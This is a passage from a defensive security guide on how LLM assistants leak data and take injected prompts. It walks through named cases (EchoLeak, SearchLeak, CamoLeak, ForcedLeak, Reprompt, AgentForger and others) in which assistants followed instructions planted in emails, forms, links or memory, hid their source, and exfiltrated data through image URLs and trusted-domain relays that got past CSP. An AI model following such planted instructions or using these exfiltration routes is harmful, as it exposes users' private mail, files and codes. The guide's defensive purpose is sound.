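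OpenAI already had controls on links, but designed them for a different danger. OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026) describes a check that allows automatic loading only of addresses that an independent index has already seen on the public web. The check is meant to keep private data from leaking inside an address. A phishing page can also be public, and OpenAI acknowledges that the check does not guarantee a page is trustworthy. Permiso's images loaded anyway, including one behind a link shortener, and its report does not discuss the check. OpenAI's *ChatGPT generated links*, a help page, adds that the application asks users to approve certain links before opening them. This lets the user read the address first, unless it is inside a QR code.

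Permiso researcher Andi Ahmeti argues in TechNadu's *When Third-Party Content Appears Inside ChatGPT Responses, Trust Gets Transferred Unintentionally* that the interface should treat content according to where it came from. Links taken from a summarised page should look different from the assistant's own, remote images from such a page should not load automatically, and QR codes should be treated as links. This works well for URLs, because the application can compare each one with those in the source page, but it is harder to apply to prose that the model has rewritten. A fake alert can also deceive users in plain text, for example by giving a telephone number, so it helps to show real account notices only in a part of the screen where the model cannot write.

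The damage can go beyond phishing. The Hacker News (2026) describes WebPromptTrap, an attack on BrowserOS, an open-source browser with a built-in agent. Hidden instructions in an article manipulated its summary, which then led users to approve an authorisation step. BrowserOS fixed this in version 0.32.0.

### Building the display step

The safest choice is to insert the answer as plain text, with a browser function that never interprets HTML. Users then see asterisks instead of bold type and lose clickable links. That may be acceptable for a short support answer.

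If the product needs formatting, the application should convert the markdown to HTML, sanitise the HTML, and insert it without further changes. Checking only the markdown would miss elements that exist only after conversion, as with the private notation in ferreiraklet's case.

When the application itself puts model text into HTML, it must encode the text to suit its position. Between tags, it mainly has to convert the characters that would open a new tag. Inside an attribute, such as an image's description, it must also convert quotation marks, because one can end the attribute and start another. Encoding does not make a link's address safe, because some addresses can run a script when clicked without using any special characters. The application should therefore accept only web addresses, and perhaps email ones. Users lose links that open other programs, but few will miss them.

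The sanitiser should work from a short list of permitted elements. A list of forbidden elements is weaker because HTML has so many ways to start a script that developers tend to miss some. For Genspark, vuvannam12082005 suggested allowing only paragraphs, italics, bold and code. Headings, lists and tables add little risk if they have no attributes. Attributes need their own list of permitted items, since one of October's Drupal flaws involved attributes from HTMX, a library that lets HTML attributes make a page send requests. This step removes the most features, because answers can no longer contain remote pictures, embedded video or forms. GitLab compromises by still allowing images hosted on its own domain. A product built to display whole generated pages can't use such a short list, and should put those pages on a separate domain.

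When an answer is streamed, the page should convert and sanitise all the text received so far at every update, because an element can begin in one fragment and end in the next. This repeats a lot of work on long answers, and the formatting may flicker. A simpler design shows plain text during streaming, then converts and sanitises the full answer once at the end, but users see raw markdown for a few seconds.

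Next, the site should set a CSP that forbids inline script, meaning script written directly into the page's HTML, including in attributes and link addresses. The site gives its own scripts an unpredictable value that changes with every page load, and the browser won't run any script without it. This policy should have blocked the inline scripts used in the DeepSeek and Genspark attacks. It doesn't directly affect users, but developers have to move inline scripts into files or mark them, and some older plug-ins and analytics tools may stop working. A trial mode, in which the browser reports violations without blocking them, helps developers find these problems in advance. The policy may not stop an attack through HTMX attributes, because the library that acts on them is one of the site's approved scripts. It also doesn't prevent a false alert.

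Finally, applications should store session tokens where scripts cannot read them. Both DeepSeek and the business-management service kept theirs in local storage, where one line of script could read them. An HttpOnly cookie would have prevented that, but it requires managing sessions on the server and adding CSRF protection. Some applications must keep a token in the page because their scripts call another company's service directly. If that token expires in minutes instead of 30 days, a thief has much less time to use it.

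## Closing the ways data can leave through the browser

A page can leak a user's email even if it blocks every hostile script. In the most common leak from LLM applications, as in the attack on GitLab Duo, the browser sends the data to the attacker's server in the URL of an image it requests. The server can return a single transparent pixel, so the user notices nothing.

### How an image request carries data

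No script runs during this leak, so blocking scripts doesn't prevent it. CSP has separate rules for scripts and images. If a policy forbids all scripts but has neither an image rule nor a default rule, the browser will load images from anywhere.

A link can carry the same data, though normally someone has to click it. PromptArmor, a security company, points out that messaging apps such as Slack and Telegram fetch previews of links in messages. If an agent replies through one of these apps, fetching the preview can send the data as soon as the reply arrives, without a click.

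Other content can also trigger requests. *Takedown* (2025), a study of coding agents, found that one agent's built-in diagram tool would load a remote image in a diagram without the user's confirmation. A rule against remote images therefore has to cover diagrams, and the same check should apply to video, fonts, stylesheets and forms.

It also has to cover every place where the output appears. Willison (2026) describes a data leak in Microsoft's Copilot Cowork, which could email the user's own inbox without approval. When the user opened such a message, its images loaded from outside servers, so injected instructions could use the images to leak OneDrive links that let anyone download a file without logging in. A strict CSP on the assistant's own page would not have applied to the mail program.

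Rehberger recalls in Embrace The Red's *OpenAI Explains URL-Based Data Exfiltration Mitigations in New Paper* that he reported this problem to OpenAI and Microsoft in 2023. In May of that year, Microsoft used a CSP to stop Bing Chat from loading such images. OpenAI added a first check in December, but Rehberger later found that its macOS and iOS apps lacked it. Willison lists the same leak in Google Bard, Writer, Amazon Q, Google NotebookLM and an earlier version of GitHub Copilot Chat.

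One request can carry roughly 1,300 English words in its address. The HTTP standard recommends that software accept addresses of at least 8,000 characters. If the server's name and other fixed parts take up 100 characters, that leaves 7,900 for data. An average English word takes up about six, including a space.

| How the model writes the text | Characters per word | Words in one address |
|---|---|---|
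| Underscores instead of spaces | 6 | About 1,300 |
| Standard encoding, with three characters for each space | 8 | About 990 |
| Two hexadecimal digits for every character | 12 | About 660 |

One image can therefore carry several short emails, and an answer can contain more than one image. This estimate is consistent with PromptArmor's tests of the email application Superhuman. *Superhuman AI Exfiltrates Emails* reports that a single response leaked the full text of several emails, and that another test leaked parts of more than 40. Limiting the length of web addresses would slow bulk theft, but a short address could still carry a six-digit login code.

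### SearchLeak: three weaknesses and one click

Varonis' *SearchLeak* (2026) describes an attack on the search feature of Microsoft 365 Copilot Enterprise, which looks through a user's work email, calendar and files. The victim clicked a link to a genuine Microsoft site, and three weaknesses did the rest:

1. **A prompt inside the link.** The link's address contained text that Copilot ran as the user's own prompt (parameter-to-prompt injection). The text told Copilot to find an email and write its title into the address of an image.
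2. **An image that loaded too early.** Microsoft's safeguard put the finished answer inside a code block, which makes the browser display HTML as text. But while the answer was still streaming, the page inserted it as live HTML, and the browser requested the image immediately. The safeguard then removed the image from view, after the request had gone.
3. **An approved service that forwarded the data.** The page's CSP blocked images from unknown domains but allowed any subdomain of bing.com. Bing's image search accepts the address of a picture and fetches it from Bing's own servers. The browser therefore made a permitted request to Bing, with the attacker's address inside it and the email's title inside that. Bing fetched the address, and the title appeared in the attacker's log.

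The last step is SSRF. Attackers typically use SSRF to reach an internal network, but here the attacker used it to avoid CSP, which applies only to the browser and has no effect on requests that Bing's servers make.

The published demonstration leaked the subject line of one email. That can be serious, because services often put login codes there. Varonis argues the method could expose anything the user can open, including meeting notes and salary files. Microsoft's *M365 Copilot Information Disclosure Vulnerability* (2026), the official record for CVE-2026-42824, is dated 4 June. Microsoft rated the flaw critical, though its numerical score is only 6.5 out of 10. Microsoft says that it has fully mitigated the flaw, that customers need to do nothing, and that it knows of no exploitation. Neither company says which of the three weaknesses Microsoft fixed.

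That omission matters because Varonis claims that "each link in the chain is necessary". This is true of the attack as Varonis built it, where fixing any one link would have stopped the demonstration. Without the prompt in the URL, Copilot would not have written the image. Without the early loading, the browser would have displayed the image's HTML as harmless text, and without Bing, the CSP would have blocked the request.

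But an attacker might have found a substitute for each of the three weaknesses. The instructions could have come from an email that Copilot found during a search rather than from a link, as happened in an earlier attack on Copilot. If the image had not loaded, an ordinary link might have carried the data, because CSP does not restrict where links lead. The victim would have had to click a second time, though. Any other approved service that fetches addresses could have replaced Bing. Varonis did not report testing these substitutes, so it is unclear which would have worked. A team that finds such a chain in its own product should repair all three weaknesses, since any it leaves can become part of another attack.

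The fix for early loading is to sanitise each update before the page inserts it, as the display step described above does. Varonis also recommends sanitising when the page renders the answer rather than afterwards. Delaying the safeguard or making it faster would not be reliable, because the browser can request an image as soon as its element is complete.

### EchoLeak: an email that needed no click

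SearchLeak resembles an attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot that the security company Aim Labs found in January 2025. *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) reconstructs that attack from public accounts. The attacker only had to send the victim an email. When the victim later asked Copilot an ordinary work question, Copilot could retrieve the email along with internal documents and follow the email's instructions.

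The attack got past four defences. The first was a classifier that looked for prompt injection in incoming text. Aim Labs wrote the instructions as if they were for the email's recipient and never mentioned an AI, and the classifier missed them. They also repeated the instructions under headings on several common topics to make Copilot likely to retrieve the email. Willison (2025) quotes examples about employee onboarding and leave of absence.

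The second was a filter that removed links to outside sites from Copilot's answers. It recognised only markdown links whose address directly follows the link text, so it missed links that use a label to refer to an address on a separate line. At this stage, the attack could leak data only if the victim clicked the link.

Aim Labs therefore switched from a link to an image. The filter for images had the same gap, so the image stayed in the answer and the browser tried to load it without a click. The fourth defence, the page's CSP, then blocked the request because the attacker's server was not on the list of approved domains.

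However, that list included a Microsoft Teams service that creates link previews and would fetch any address it received. As with Bing in SearchLeak, the browser contacted an approved Microsoft domain, and the service passed the secret on. The email also told Copilot not to mention the email in its answer, so the victim was unlikely to notice where the odd image came from.

Accounts of this last step differ. Willison calls the Teams address an "open redirect", one that sends the browser to another address, while Reddy and Gujral describe a fetch by Microsoft's server. The difference affects the repair because browsers check the CSP again after a redirect. A 2016 change to WebKit, the browser engine used in Safari, shows that the browser compares the new address with the approved list but ignores the path, the part after the domain name. A redirect to the attacker's own domain would therefore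 have failed, but a fetch by Microsoft's server avoids the check completely.

The same rule makes it risky to approve only one folder on a shared domain. If anything in the approved folder redirects to another folder on that domain, the browser will follow the redirect and load the image.

Aim Labs' *EchoLeak* explains that the attack could expose anything in Copilot's context, including the chat history and any files Copilot had retrieved. Microsoft fixed the flaw on its servers in May 2025 and disclosed the flaw in June as CVE-2025-32711. According to Aim Labs, Microsoft confirmed that no customers were affected. SearchLeak's use of Bing a year later suggests that Microsoft had not checked every approved service for the same behaviour.

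Reddy and Gujral also rate eight defences against each step of the attack. They ran no experiments, so their ratings are reasoned guesses, although one sentence in the paper refers to "our tests". They expect a signed media proxy to stop leaks through images. Such a proxy fetches images only from addresses with a valid signature. GitHub had one, but an attack on its assistant got around it.

### CamoLeak: spelling out a secret with approved images

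GitHub's CSP stops its pages from loading images directly from outside sites. When someone saves a document with an outside image, GitHub replaces the address with one on its own proxy, Camo, and adds a signature that only GitHub can create. Camo fetches the image only if the signature is valid. An LLM cannot create a signature, so it cannot write private data into a new address and have Camo fetch it.

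Legit Security's *CamoLeak* describes how the company got data out anyway in June 2025. Its researcher used a GitHub service to obtain signed addresses for a set of invisible images on his own server, one for each letter and symbol. He put these addresses in a hidden comment on a pull request, along with instructions for GitHub Copilot Chat. When another user asked Copilot about the pull request, Copilot used that user's permissions to look up private text and spelled it out as a row of images. The researcher could read the text from the order in which his server received the image requests.

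He also told Copilot to add a random number to each address, so that a repeated letter would cause a new request instead of loading from a cache. In the demonstrations, the attack leaked the description of an unfixed vulnerability from a private project. It also searched a victim's code for Amazon cloud keys and leaked what it found.

The signatures worked as designed, proving that GitHub had approved each address. But the secret was in the choice and order of the addresses, and the proxy did not control either.

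This method is slow for long documents but fast for short secrets. If an attacker has *N* addresses to choose from, each request can carry at most log₂ *N* bits. With 36 addresses, one for each letter and digit, each request can carry one character, or about 5.2 bits. At that rate, the 1,300 words that fit into one free-form address would need thousands of requests, but a six-digit login code would need only six. An attacker who prepared 1,000 addresses for the first three digits and another 1,000 for the last three would need only two requests, which could arrive in either order.

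By 14 August 2025, GitHub had fixed the flaw by turning off all images in Copilot Chat. MITRE's *color-name@2.0.1 contains malware after npm account takeover* (2025) assigns CVE-2025-59145, an identifier sometimes attached to CamoLeak, to malware in an unrelated JavaScript package, so that number is not a reliable way to check for the fix.

### ForcedLeak and other unsafe entries on approved lists

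Attackers could exploit ForcedLeak, a flaw Noma Security found in Salesforce's AI agent platform, Agentforce, without a service that forwards requests. Many companies collect enquiries from potential customers through a Salesforce form on their websites, which anyone can fill in. Noma submitted an enquiry containing instructions. When an employee later asked the Agentforce assistant about it, the assistant collected other customers' email addresses and wrote them into an image's URL.

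Willison (2025) explains that the browser loaded it because Salesforce's CSP still approved a domain with a Salesforce-like name whose registration had expired. Noma's researchers registered the domain, and the browser sent them the data. According to The Hacker News (2025), Salesforce has since recovered the domain and now blocks its agents from sending output to addresses not on a trusted list.

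The new list did not end attacks through public forms. OECD's *Prompt Injection Attacks Lead to Data Leaks* (2026) reports that Capsule Security found further leaks through such forms in both Agentforce and Microsoft's Copilot Studio. Salesforce and Microsoft issued patches.

An approved domain can also be unsafe if it stores data where an attacker can read it. Superhuman's CSP allowed images from docs.google.com, which hosts Google Forms. A form can accept an answer included in its URL, so the attacker created a form and had the assistant add the victim's emails to its URL and use that as an image address. When the browser tried to load the image, it submitted the emails to the form. Superhuman disabled the affected features on the first working day after PromptArmor's report and later released permanent fixes. PromptArmor's *Codex Exfiltrates Connector Data* describes the same method working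 against OpenAI's Codex agent in April 2026. OpenAI has also fixed the problem.

Allowlists that restrict an agent's own network access can fail the same way. Willison reports that Claude Cowork could contact only certain domains, one of which was Anthropic's own API. PromptArmor gave the agent an attacker's API key and made it upload the victim's files to the attacker's account. The default allowlist in Google's coding tool Antigravity included webhook.site, a service for recording incoming requests.

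An approved domain is therefore safe only if no outsider can buy it, make it fetch or redirect to another address, or read what it receives. A company's good reputation doesn't guarantee any of these conditions. Approving every subdomain of a large company's domain is especially risky, because the approval also covers services the company hasn't launched yet.

### Auditing an approved list

An audit should cover every page and app that displays model output, and should check the policy the browser actually receives as well as the one in the documentation. The following order avoids spending time on entries that nobody needs:

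1. **Collect the rules.** Record the approved sources for images, video, fonts, stylesheets, frames, forms and background requests. Note any type of content that has no rule and is not covered by the default. Check mobile and desktop apps separately, because they may not enforce CSP.
2. **Find out what the product uses.** Run a strict policy in CSP's trial mode. trackr.live's *The Model Writes the URL That Leaks Your Data* recommends running it long enough to include rare tasks, such as quarterly reports. Then remove the entries that nothing uses.
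3. **Confirm who controls each domain.** Check who registered it, when the registration expires, and whether any subdomain points to a cloud service that the company has stopped using. On shared storage, find out whether other customers can create files under the same domain.
4. **Look for services that pass data on.** Search each domain for link previews, image converters, translation tools and redirects. On systems the team may test, submit the address of a server it controls and see whether a request arrives. Also look for forms, uploads and logs that an outsider can read.
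5. **Narrow what remains.** Replace each wildcard with a single host that only serves stored files. If a necessary host also offers a service that fetches addresses, move the images elsewhere or disable that service.
6. **Repeat the check.** Give every entry an owner and a review date, and set an alert well before any domain expires.

CSP reports can help with the second step but not the fourth, because they can show that a browser contacted Bing but not that Bing then contacted another server. The image host also needs its own check. After finding a similar leak in Notion, PromptArmor advised the company to make sure that its image delivery network could not defeat the CSP by redirecting requests.

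Monitoring network traffic is a useful backup, but simple rules would miss these attacks. SearchLeak sent an ordinary email title to a well-known domain, so it would not have triggered an alarm for unknown domains or long random strings. trackr.live suggests looking for outside addresses nested inside requests to trusted services. Logs detailed enough to show these addresses may also contain the stolen login codes, so the team has to restrict access to the logs.

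### Choosing between blocking, checking and asking

A closed list of destinations is more dependable than an instruction to keep secrets. *The Framing Gap* (2026) tested agents that held a confidential value and read a web page containing an attack. Reworded attacks succeeded 31.9% of the time. Telling the model not to reveal the value "in any form" reduced this to zero, but when the instruction omitted that phrase, the rate was 48.8%. A closed list also gave zero, necessarily, because the agent could not send anything to the attacker. That result assumes the list has no unsafe entries, and Microsoft and Salesforce both failed to maintain such a list.

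Developers have several ways to control images, and they differ in what they still allow an attacker to do:

| Choice | What can still leak | Cost to users |
|---|---|---|
| Block all remote images | Data in links that users click | No outside pictures or charts |
| Allow only images stored by the application | Data in links, or through a host that fetches other addresses | Pictures appear only if the application has already copied them |
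| Fetch only addresses already known to be public | Short secrets, through the choice of address | New and private pictures may not load |
| Ask the user each time | Whatever the user approves | Frequent interruptions |

Blocking remote images is the best default for an assistant that reads private data. GitHub chose it after CamoLeak, and most text answers lose little without images. If pictures are important, the application can copy them to its own storage when a user adds a document, before the model reads the document. The browser then contacts only the application, so an attacker can't see which picture the model includes in its answer. The copying service must not accept addresses from the model, or it will become another relay like Bing's.

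A general assistant that searches the web may need images from sites nobody can list in advance. OpenAI handles this by checking each exact address against an index of the public web, which should not contain an address into which the model has just written a user's email. This check also addresses redirects from a trusted site to another site, which a list of trusted domains can miss if it is applied only to the first address.

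The check still allows a version of CamoLeak. According to Embrace The Red, a moderately large blog may already have 36 indexed pages, enough to represent every letter and digit. Claude's page-fetching tool had a related weakness when it followed links one letter at a time. Rehberger suggests preventing an agent from opening the same address twice in a session. This would make it harder to spell out words with repeated letters, but it would not stop the two-request theft of a login code, which uses each address only once. A proxy could prevent that theft by showing saved copies and never contacting the original site during the conversation, but some pictures would be out of date.

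Rehberger also warned that some of OpenAI's developers might not know about the check or use it. The Codex leak suggests he was right to worry. OpenAI described the check in January 2026, but in April Codex still loaded a URL that the model had just filled with a user's emails.

Asking the user for approval makes more sense for links than for images, because people can decide whether to visit a site but can't be expected to approve every picture in an answer. OpenAI acknowledges that frequent warnings teach people to click through them, and its system warns only about unverified addresses. In some cases it shows the user the information that would be sent, which is much clearer than a long encoded address. An application can reduce warnings further by asking only when the model has composed or changed the address, and not when the user typed it.

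## Protecting the requests that put text into the assistant

Closing outbound channels limits what an injected prompt can leak, but doesn't stop the prompt from getting in. In most of the attacks above, the model read the attacker's text in a file, a comment or an email. A web flaw can also let another site send the text to the assistant as the user. A forged request can change data the assistant stores, such as its memory, or a link can carry a prompt that runs when the page opens, as in SearchLeak. In both cases, the text appears to come from the user, so a filter that checks only emails and web pages will miss it.

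### Tainted Memories: a forged request with a delayed effect

ChatGPT can keep a memory, a set of notes about the user that the application adds to later prompts. In October 2025, the browser security vendor LayerX reported that a CSRF flaw let other sites write to this memory, an attack it named Tainted Memories.

In the first phase, a user who is logged in to ChatGPT follows a link to a hostile page, which sends a request to ChatGPT. The browser attaches the user's credentials, and ChatGPT saves the attacker's instructions as a memory without the user noticing.

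The second phase starts when the user next asks ChatGPT for something ordinary. The application adds the planted memory to the prompt, and the model may follow it. In LayerX's demonstration, the user asked for code, and ChatGPT wrote a script that would also download a program from an outside server and run it. ChatGPT added a warning, but LayerX thought it was easy to miss. LayerX calls this remote code execution, which slightly overstates the demonstration, because the user would still have to run the script. A coding agent that runs its own scripts could remove that step.

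This delay makes the attack different from ordinary CSRF. A forged bank transfer does its harm once, immediately, and leaves a record, whereas a forged memory can affect many conversations on every device where the user logs in. A link opened at home can therefore change the code ChatGPT writes at work. By then the user may have forgotten the hostile page, and the harm looks like a bad answer. But the attacker has less control, because the memory may not affect the model's answers or the user may never ask a relevant question.

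LayerX withheld the technical details to prevent others from copying the attack, so outsiders can't tell which request the page forged or why ChatGPT accepted it. LayerX's definition of CSRF includes links, so the attack may have used a link that ran a prompt. Tenable's *OpenAI ChatGPT Prompt Injection via ?q= Parameter in Web Interface* describes such a link, which submitted its text to ChatGPT without confirmation. The fix depends on whether the attack used a link like this, because a CSRF token would stop a forged write but not a prompt that asks ChatGPT to remember something.

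LayerX also claims that users of Atlas, OpenAI's browser, are up to 90% more exposed to phishing than users of Chrome or Edge. In its test, Atlas stopped six of 103 attacks (5.8%), while Edge stopped 53%. The 90% figure seems to mean that Atlas stopped about 90% fewer attacks than Edge. Atlas let through about twice as many. The test may indicate how easily a user could reach a hostile page, but it is not evidence about the memory flaw, which LayerX says affects ChatGPT in any browser.

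LayerX reported the flaw to OpenAI. Neither LayerX's report nor The Hacker News' *New ChatGPT Atlas Browser* (2025) includes a response from OpenAI or mentions a fix, and OpenAI does not appear to have commented publicly. It is unclear whether the flaw still exists. Users can look for unfamiliar memories in ChatGPT's settings and delete them.

### Tokens and origin checks

Developers should protect requests that write to the assistant's memory as carefully as a bank protects transfers. The same applies to any other request that changes what the assistant will later read or do, such as changes to standing instructions, connected accounts, approval settings and schedules. The login form also needs protection, because an attacker who logs a user in to the attacker's account without the user noticing can read the conversations the user then has there.

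Each of these requests should include a CSRF token tied to the user's session. The server should also check the Origin header, which the browser sets to the origin that sent the request. A hostile page cannot alter this header. The server should accept only exact matches with allowed origins, because a rule that accepts any address ending in the company's domain also accepts a compromised subdomain.

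The SameSite cookie setting is a useful backup. When it is set to Lax, the browser withholds the cookie if another site submits a form with the POST method, which applications normally use for changes, but sends it when the user follows a link. The server should therefore never change anything just because someone opened a URL. Developers should set SameSite explicitly, because browsers differ in how they treat cookies without it.

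These checks fail if an attacker's script runs on the assistant's own origin. A CSRF token is secret only because the same-origin policy prevents other sites from reading the page that contains it. An XSS script runs inside that page, so it can read the token, or request a new one, and then send a request that makes the change. The browser adds the right cookie and Origin header, even if the cookie is HttpOnly.

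*Do the Math* (Goyal, 2026) describes such a script on ChatGPT. An attacker could publish a conversation with the normal sharing feature, and when another logged-in user opened it, the attacker's code ran as part of chatgpt.com. Goyal's team used this to list the victim's conversations, read a private one and send its contents to an outside server. The code could call ChatGPT's services as the victim, so it could presumably have changed memories too, though Goyal does not report trying this. OpenAI fixed the flaw on 26 October 2026.

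A script on a subdomain has less power. SameSite doesn't protect against it, but the script normally can't read a token on the main site, so a token tied to the session still works. Some applications only compare the token in the request with a copy in a cookie. This is weaker, because a subdomain can often set a cookie for the whole domain and so supply both copies.

The application can ask for the password or a passkey again before the most dangerous changes, such as turning off approvals. A hostile script might still trick the user into providing it, but could not make the change silently.

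### Why a link can get past CSRF defences

Many assistants accept a prompt in the URL, often in a parameter called `q`. This lets a browser shortcut or a button on another site open a chat with the prompt already typed. If the page also submits the prompt automatically, an attacker can give instructions to a user's assistant by getting the user to click a link.

The usual CSRF defences do not stop this, because every request is genuine:

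1. The user clicks a link to the assistant's real site. The browser treats this as ordinary navigation and sends cookies marked SameSite=Lax.
2. The server returns the page without asking for a CSRF token, because people have to be able to arrive from elsewhere and opening a page is not supposed to change anything.
3. The page's own script takes the prompt from the address and sends it to the server. This request has the right origin, the user's cookie and any token the application requires.

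Strict cookies do not reliably prevent this attack. The browser withholds them in the first step, but the prompt can still run if the server returns the page to visitors who seem to be logged out. The browser then sends the cookies in the third step, because that request comes from the site itself.

The dependable place to stop the attack is the page's own code, which decides whether to send the prompt. The server can't reliably detect the link in the first step. Modern browsers send a Sec-Fetch-Site header that shows whether another site started the navigation, but when a user opens a link from a desktop mail program, the browser may report it as if the user had typed the address. If the prompt comes after a # sign in the address, the browser doesn't send that part to the server.

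### Reprompt and CoSnitch: two links into Microsoft Copilot

Varonis' *Reprompt* (2026) describes an attack on Copilot Personal, Microsoft's assistant for consumers. A link opened Copilot's real site with a prompt in the q parameter, and Copilot ran the prompt as the page loaded. A safeguard was supposed to remove private data from any address before Copilot fetched it, but the safeguard checked only the first request, so the researchers told Copilot to do everything twice. In one test, the first request went out without a secret phrase and the second included it.

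The attacker's server replied to each request with another instruction. One by one, Copilot sent the server the user's name, their location and a summary of their last conversation, and the exchange could continue after the user closed the tab. Anyone inspecting the link would have seen only the opening instructions, because the server sent the rest later.

According to BeyondMachines, Varonis reported the flaw on 31 August 2025 and Microsoft patched it on 13 January 2026. TechRadar's *Microsoft Copilot AI attack took just a single click to compromise users* overstates the patch by describing it as blocking prompt injection through URLs, since Microsoft did not fix another such route into Copilot Personal until August.

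Varonis' *CoSnitch* (2026) describes this second route. It states that q only fills in the prompt and the user must still press Enter, but in Varonis' account of Reprompt, q runs the prompt without that step. Microsoft may have changed q between the two tests, but Varonis reported CoSnitch in December 2025, before the January patch, and does not explain the difference.

The new attack added a second, undocumented parameter that made the prompt run automatically. The researchers learned about it by repeatedly asking Copilot why a link couldn't run a prompt. In one of its refusals, Copilot described the parameter and the protections that were supposed to have disabled it. An attacker might also have found it in the page's code, so leaving a parameter undocumented is not much protection.

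The link made Copilot search the victim's connected Gmail account, write what it found into a web address and fetch that address. In one test, Copilot retrieved an email containing a password. Copilot's fetching tool made the request, so a CSP on the page would not have blocked it.

CoSnitch could also plant a memory without a forged request. If a user asked Copilot to summarise a hostile page, hidden text on the page could make Copilot save an instruction as a memory. In one example, the planted memory led Copilot to tell the user that a known software vulnerability posed no risk. The memory had no expiry date and remained after the user's password changed or their sessions ended.

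Microsoft fixed CoSnitch on its servers on 18 August 2026, and Varonis has seen no evidence that attackers used it. TechRadar's *Experts manage to hack Microsoft Copilot by continually asking it questions* lists it as CVE-2026-24301, with a severity of 8.8 out of 10. Microsoft has not published how the fix works. TechRadar speculates that Microsoft told Copilot not to explain its guardrails, but that instruction alone would have hidden the parameter without disabling it.

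### RovoBlast: one link for many companies

Rovo, Atlassian's assistant for businesses, can search Atlassian products such as Jira and Confluence, and connected services such as Slack and Microsoft 365. Varonis' *RovoBlast* (2026) describes a link that placed a prompt in Rovo's chat and ran it in the user's session. Rovo did not warn the user, require confirmation or label the prompt as coming from a link.

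A Rovo URL can include the identifier of the user's organisation. When the researchers left it blank, Atlassian redirected the user to their default organisation. An attacker could therefore send the same link to people at many companies without knowing their organisations' identifiers.

To get data out, Varonis used ResearchAgent, a built-in tool that can browse any website. The prompt could make Rovo collect internal documents and send their contents to an outside site as part of a research task. The researchers usually needed no special wording to get around Rovo's guardrails.

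Customers could not fully uninstall Rovo, so Varonis advised them to disconnect services they did not need and turn off browsing agents. Mascellino (2026), in *Researchers Uncover RovoBlast Vulnerability in Atlassian AI Assistant*, confirms that Atlassian has fixed the flaw, but neither Mascellino nor Varonis describes the fix.

### AgentForger: a link that built an agent

Workspace Agents is a ChatGPT feature that lets employees describe an agent in ordinary language, connect it to services such as Outlook and run it on a schedule. Zenity Labs found that the page for building agents accepted an instruction from its URL and submitted it automatically. Zenity named the attack AgentForger.

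The victim only had to click the researchers' link once. The link instructed the builder to create an agent, attach the services the victim had already connected and stop asking for approval. The builder then published the agent and scheduled it to run every five minutes. It also started the agent in Preview Mode, which uses the real accounts. From then on, the agent checked the victim's inbox for the attacker's emails, carried out the instructions in them and emailed back the results.

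The attack worked only if the victim was logged in, had access to Workspace Agents and had connected at least one service. The agent used existing connections, so no new consent screen appeared.

Zenity Labs reported the flaw on 4 June 2026, and OpenAI fixed it on 8 June. Zenity Labs does not explain what OpenAI changed. Stopping the page from submitting a link's prompt would block this route, but the researchers identified a second cause: a prompt could turn off the approval setting. If a prompt can still do that, hidden instructions in a document that the builder reads might do the same. An approval setting should change only through a control that the model cannot operate.

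Zenity Labs calls the attack a form of CSRF. SecurityWeek's *OpenAI Fixes ChatGPT Agent Flaw* makes the same comparison, but notes that traditional CSRF causes one unintended action, while this attack created a system that kept acting. The label fairly describes the result, but it could mislead a developer about the fix. Adding a CSRF token to the builder's requests would not have helped, because the builder's own page was sending them.

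### Choosing controls for each route

Developers need more than one control, because each covers only some of the routes:

| Control | Forged request from another site | Link that runs a prompt | Web page that makes the model save a memory | Script on the assistant's own origin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CSRF token | Stops it | No effect | No effect | No effect |
| Origin check on changes | Stops it | No effect | No effect | No effect |
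| Prompt filled in but not sent | No effect | Stops it unless the user presses Send | No effect | No effect |
| User approval for each memory | Stops the write if the request cannot also forge the approval | Stops planted memories but not other actions | Stops it unless the user approves | No effect if the script can press the button |

### Filling in a prompt without sending it

Reprompt, CoSnitch, RovoBlast and AgentForger all depended on a prompt that ran without the user sending it. The page should put the text in the input box and wait for the user to send it. Varonis advises users to read a prompt that appears automatically before they run it, which they can do only if the page doesn't send it first.

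Some details determine whether waiting actually protects the user:

- The box should show the entire prompt, because a long one can hide its harmful part below the visible lines. The page should also remove invisible characters.
- A label should state that a link supplied the text.
- The site should use CSP to stop other sites from displaying the assistant in a frame. Otherwise, a hostile page could make the frame transparent and trick the user into clicking Send.
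- Developers should delete old parameters that send prompts automatically, and check the mobile and desktop apps for links that do the same.

Some users will press Send without reading the message. When a conversation starts from a link, the application can limit the damage by withholding access to memory and connected accounts until the user turns them on. This is a nuisance for people who use such links for routine work, but they can see what they are enabling.

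Waiting also inconveniences people who use an assistant as their browser's search engine, since they expect an answer as soon as they press Enter in the address bar. The application could still answer immediately if it runs the prompt without access to private data or tools. For buttons inside its own product, it could put a single-use value tied to the user's session in the link and run the prompt automatically only when that value is valid, so an outsider could not create a working link.

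### Controlling what enters memory

A token can't stop the model from saving a memory itself after reading a hostile page, so the application needs to show the user the exact text before saving it, and the server should refuse to store it until the user approves. The approval has to come from a button outside the conversation, because injected text could make the model falsely indicate that the user had agreed.

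Assistants save many harmless details, so the application should not ask the user to approve every one. Deciding when to ask based on a memory's source is safer than checking whether it contains commands, because a planted memory can also be a false statement that looks like any other fact, such as the wallet address in Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian's example. The application could automatically save what the user typed, but require approval if the model had read any outside content earlier in the conversation. Text that a link filled in should count as outside content, even if the user pressed Send.

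This requires a record of where each memory came from, known as its provenance. The record should include the time, the conversation and message that led to the memory, any outside pages or emails the model had read by then, and the route the request took to the server. The server should record these facts itself instead of asking the model to explain them. A forged write might then stand out because no conversation led to it. If the team discovers a hostile page, it can find and delete the memories that came from that page in every user's account.

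The record can also help prevent harm. For example, the application could leave out memories from outside sources whenever the assistant can send money or run code. Ordinary code, not the model, has to filter them out while building the prompt. When an assistant merges several memories into one, the new memory should list all of their sources. Otherwise, merging could make an attacker's text look like the user's own.

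After an attack, an agent like the one in AgentForger could continue to read the attacker's emails even if the team changes the password and ends the user's sessions. The team should therefore also check the user's standing instructions, approval settings and scheduled agents, along with a log of memory writes. Varonis warns that security tools are unlikely to flag these writes, so the application needs to keep the log itself.

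## Securing assistants that run in the browser or on the user's machine

An assistant on a website can normally act only through that site and the accounts connected to it, while one built into the browser or added as an extension can act on any site where the user is logged in. Some assistants also run as programs on the user's computer, where they can open files and run commands. Developers of browser and local assistants have to decide which pages and programs may give the assistant instructions, and which sites it may use while carrying them out.

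### How an assistant carries data between origins

The same-origin policy still stops a script on a recipe blog from reading the mailbox in the next tab, but it doesn't stop the assistant, which sees pages and clicks on them as the user does. If hidden text on the blog causes the assistant to open the mailbox, copy a message and paste it into the blog's comment form, the browser allows every request.

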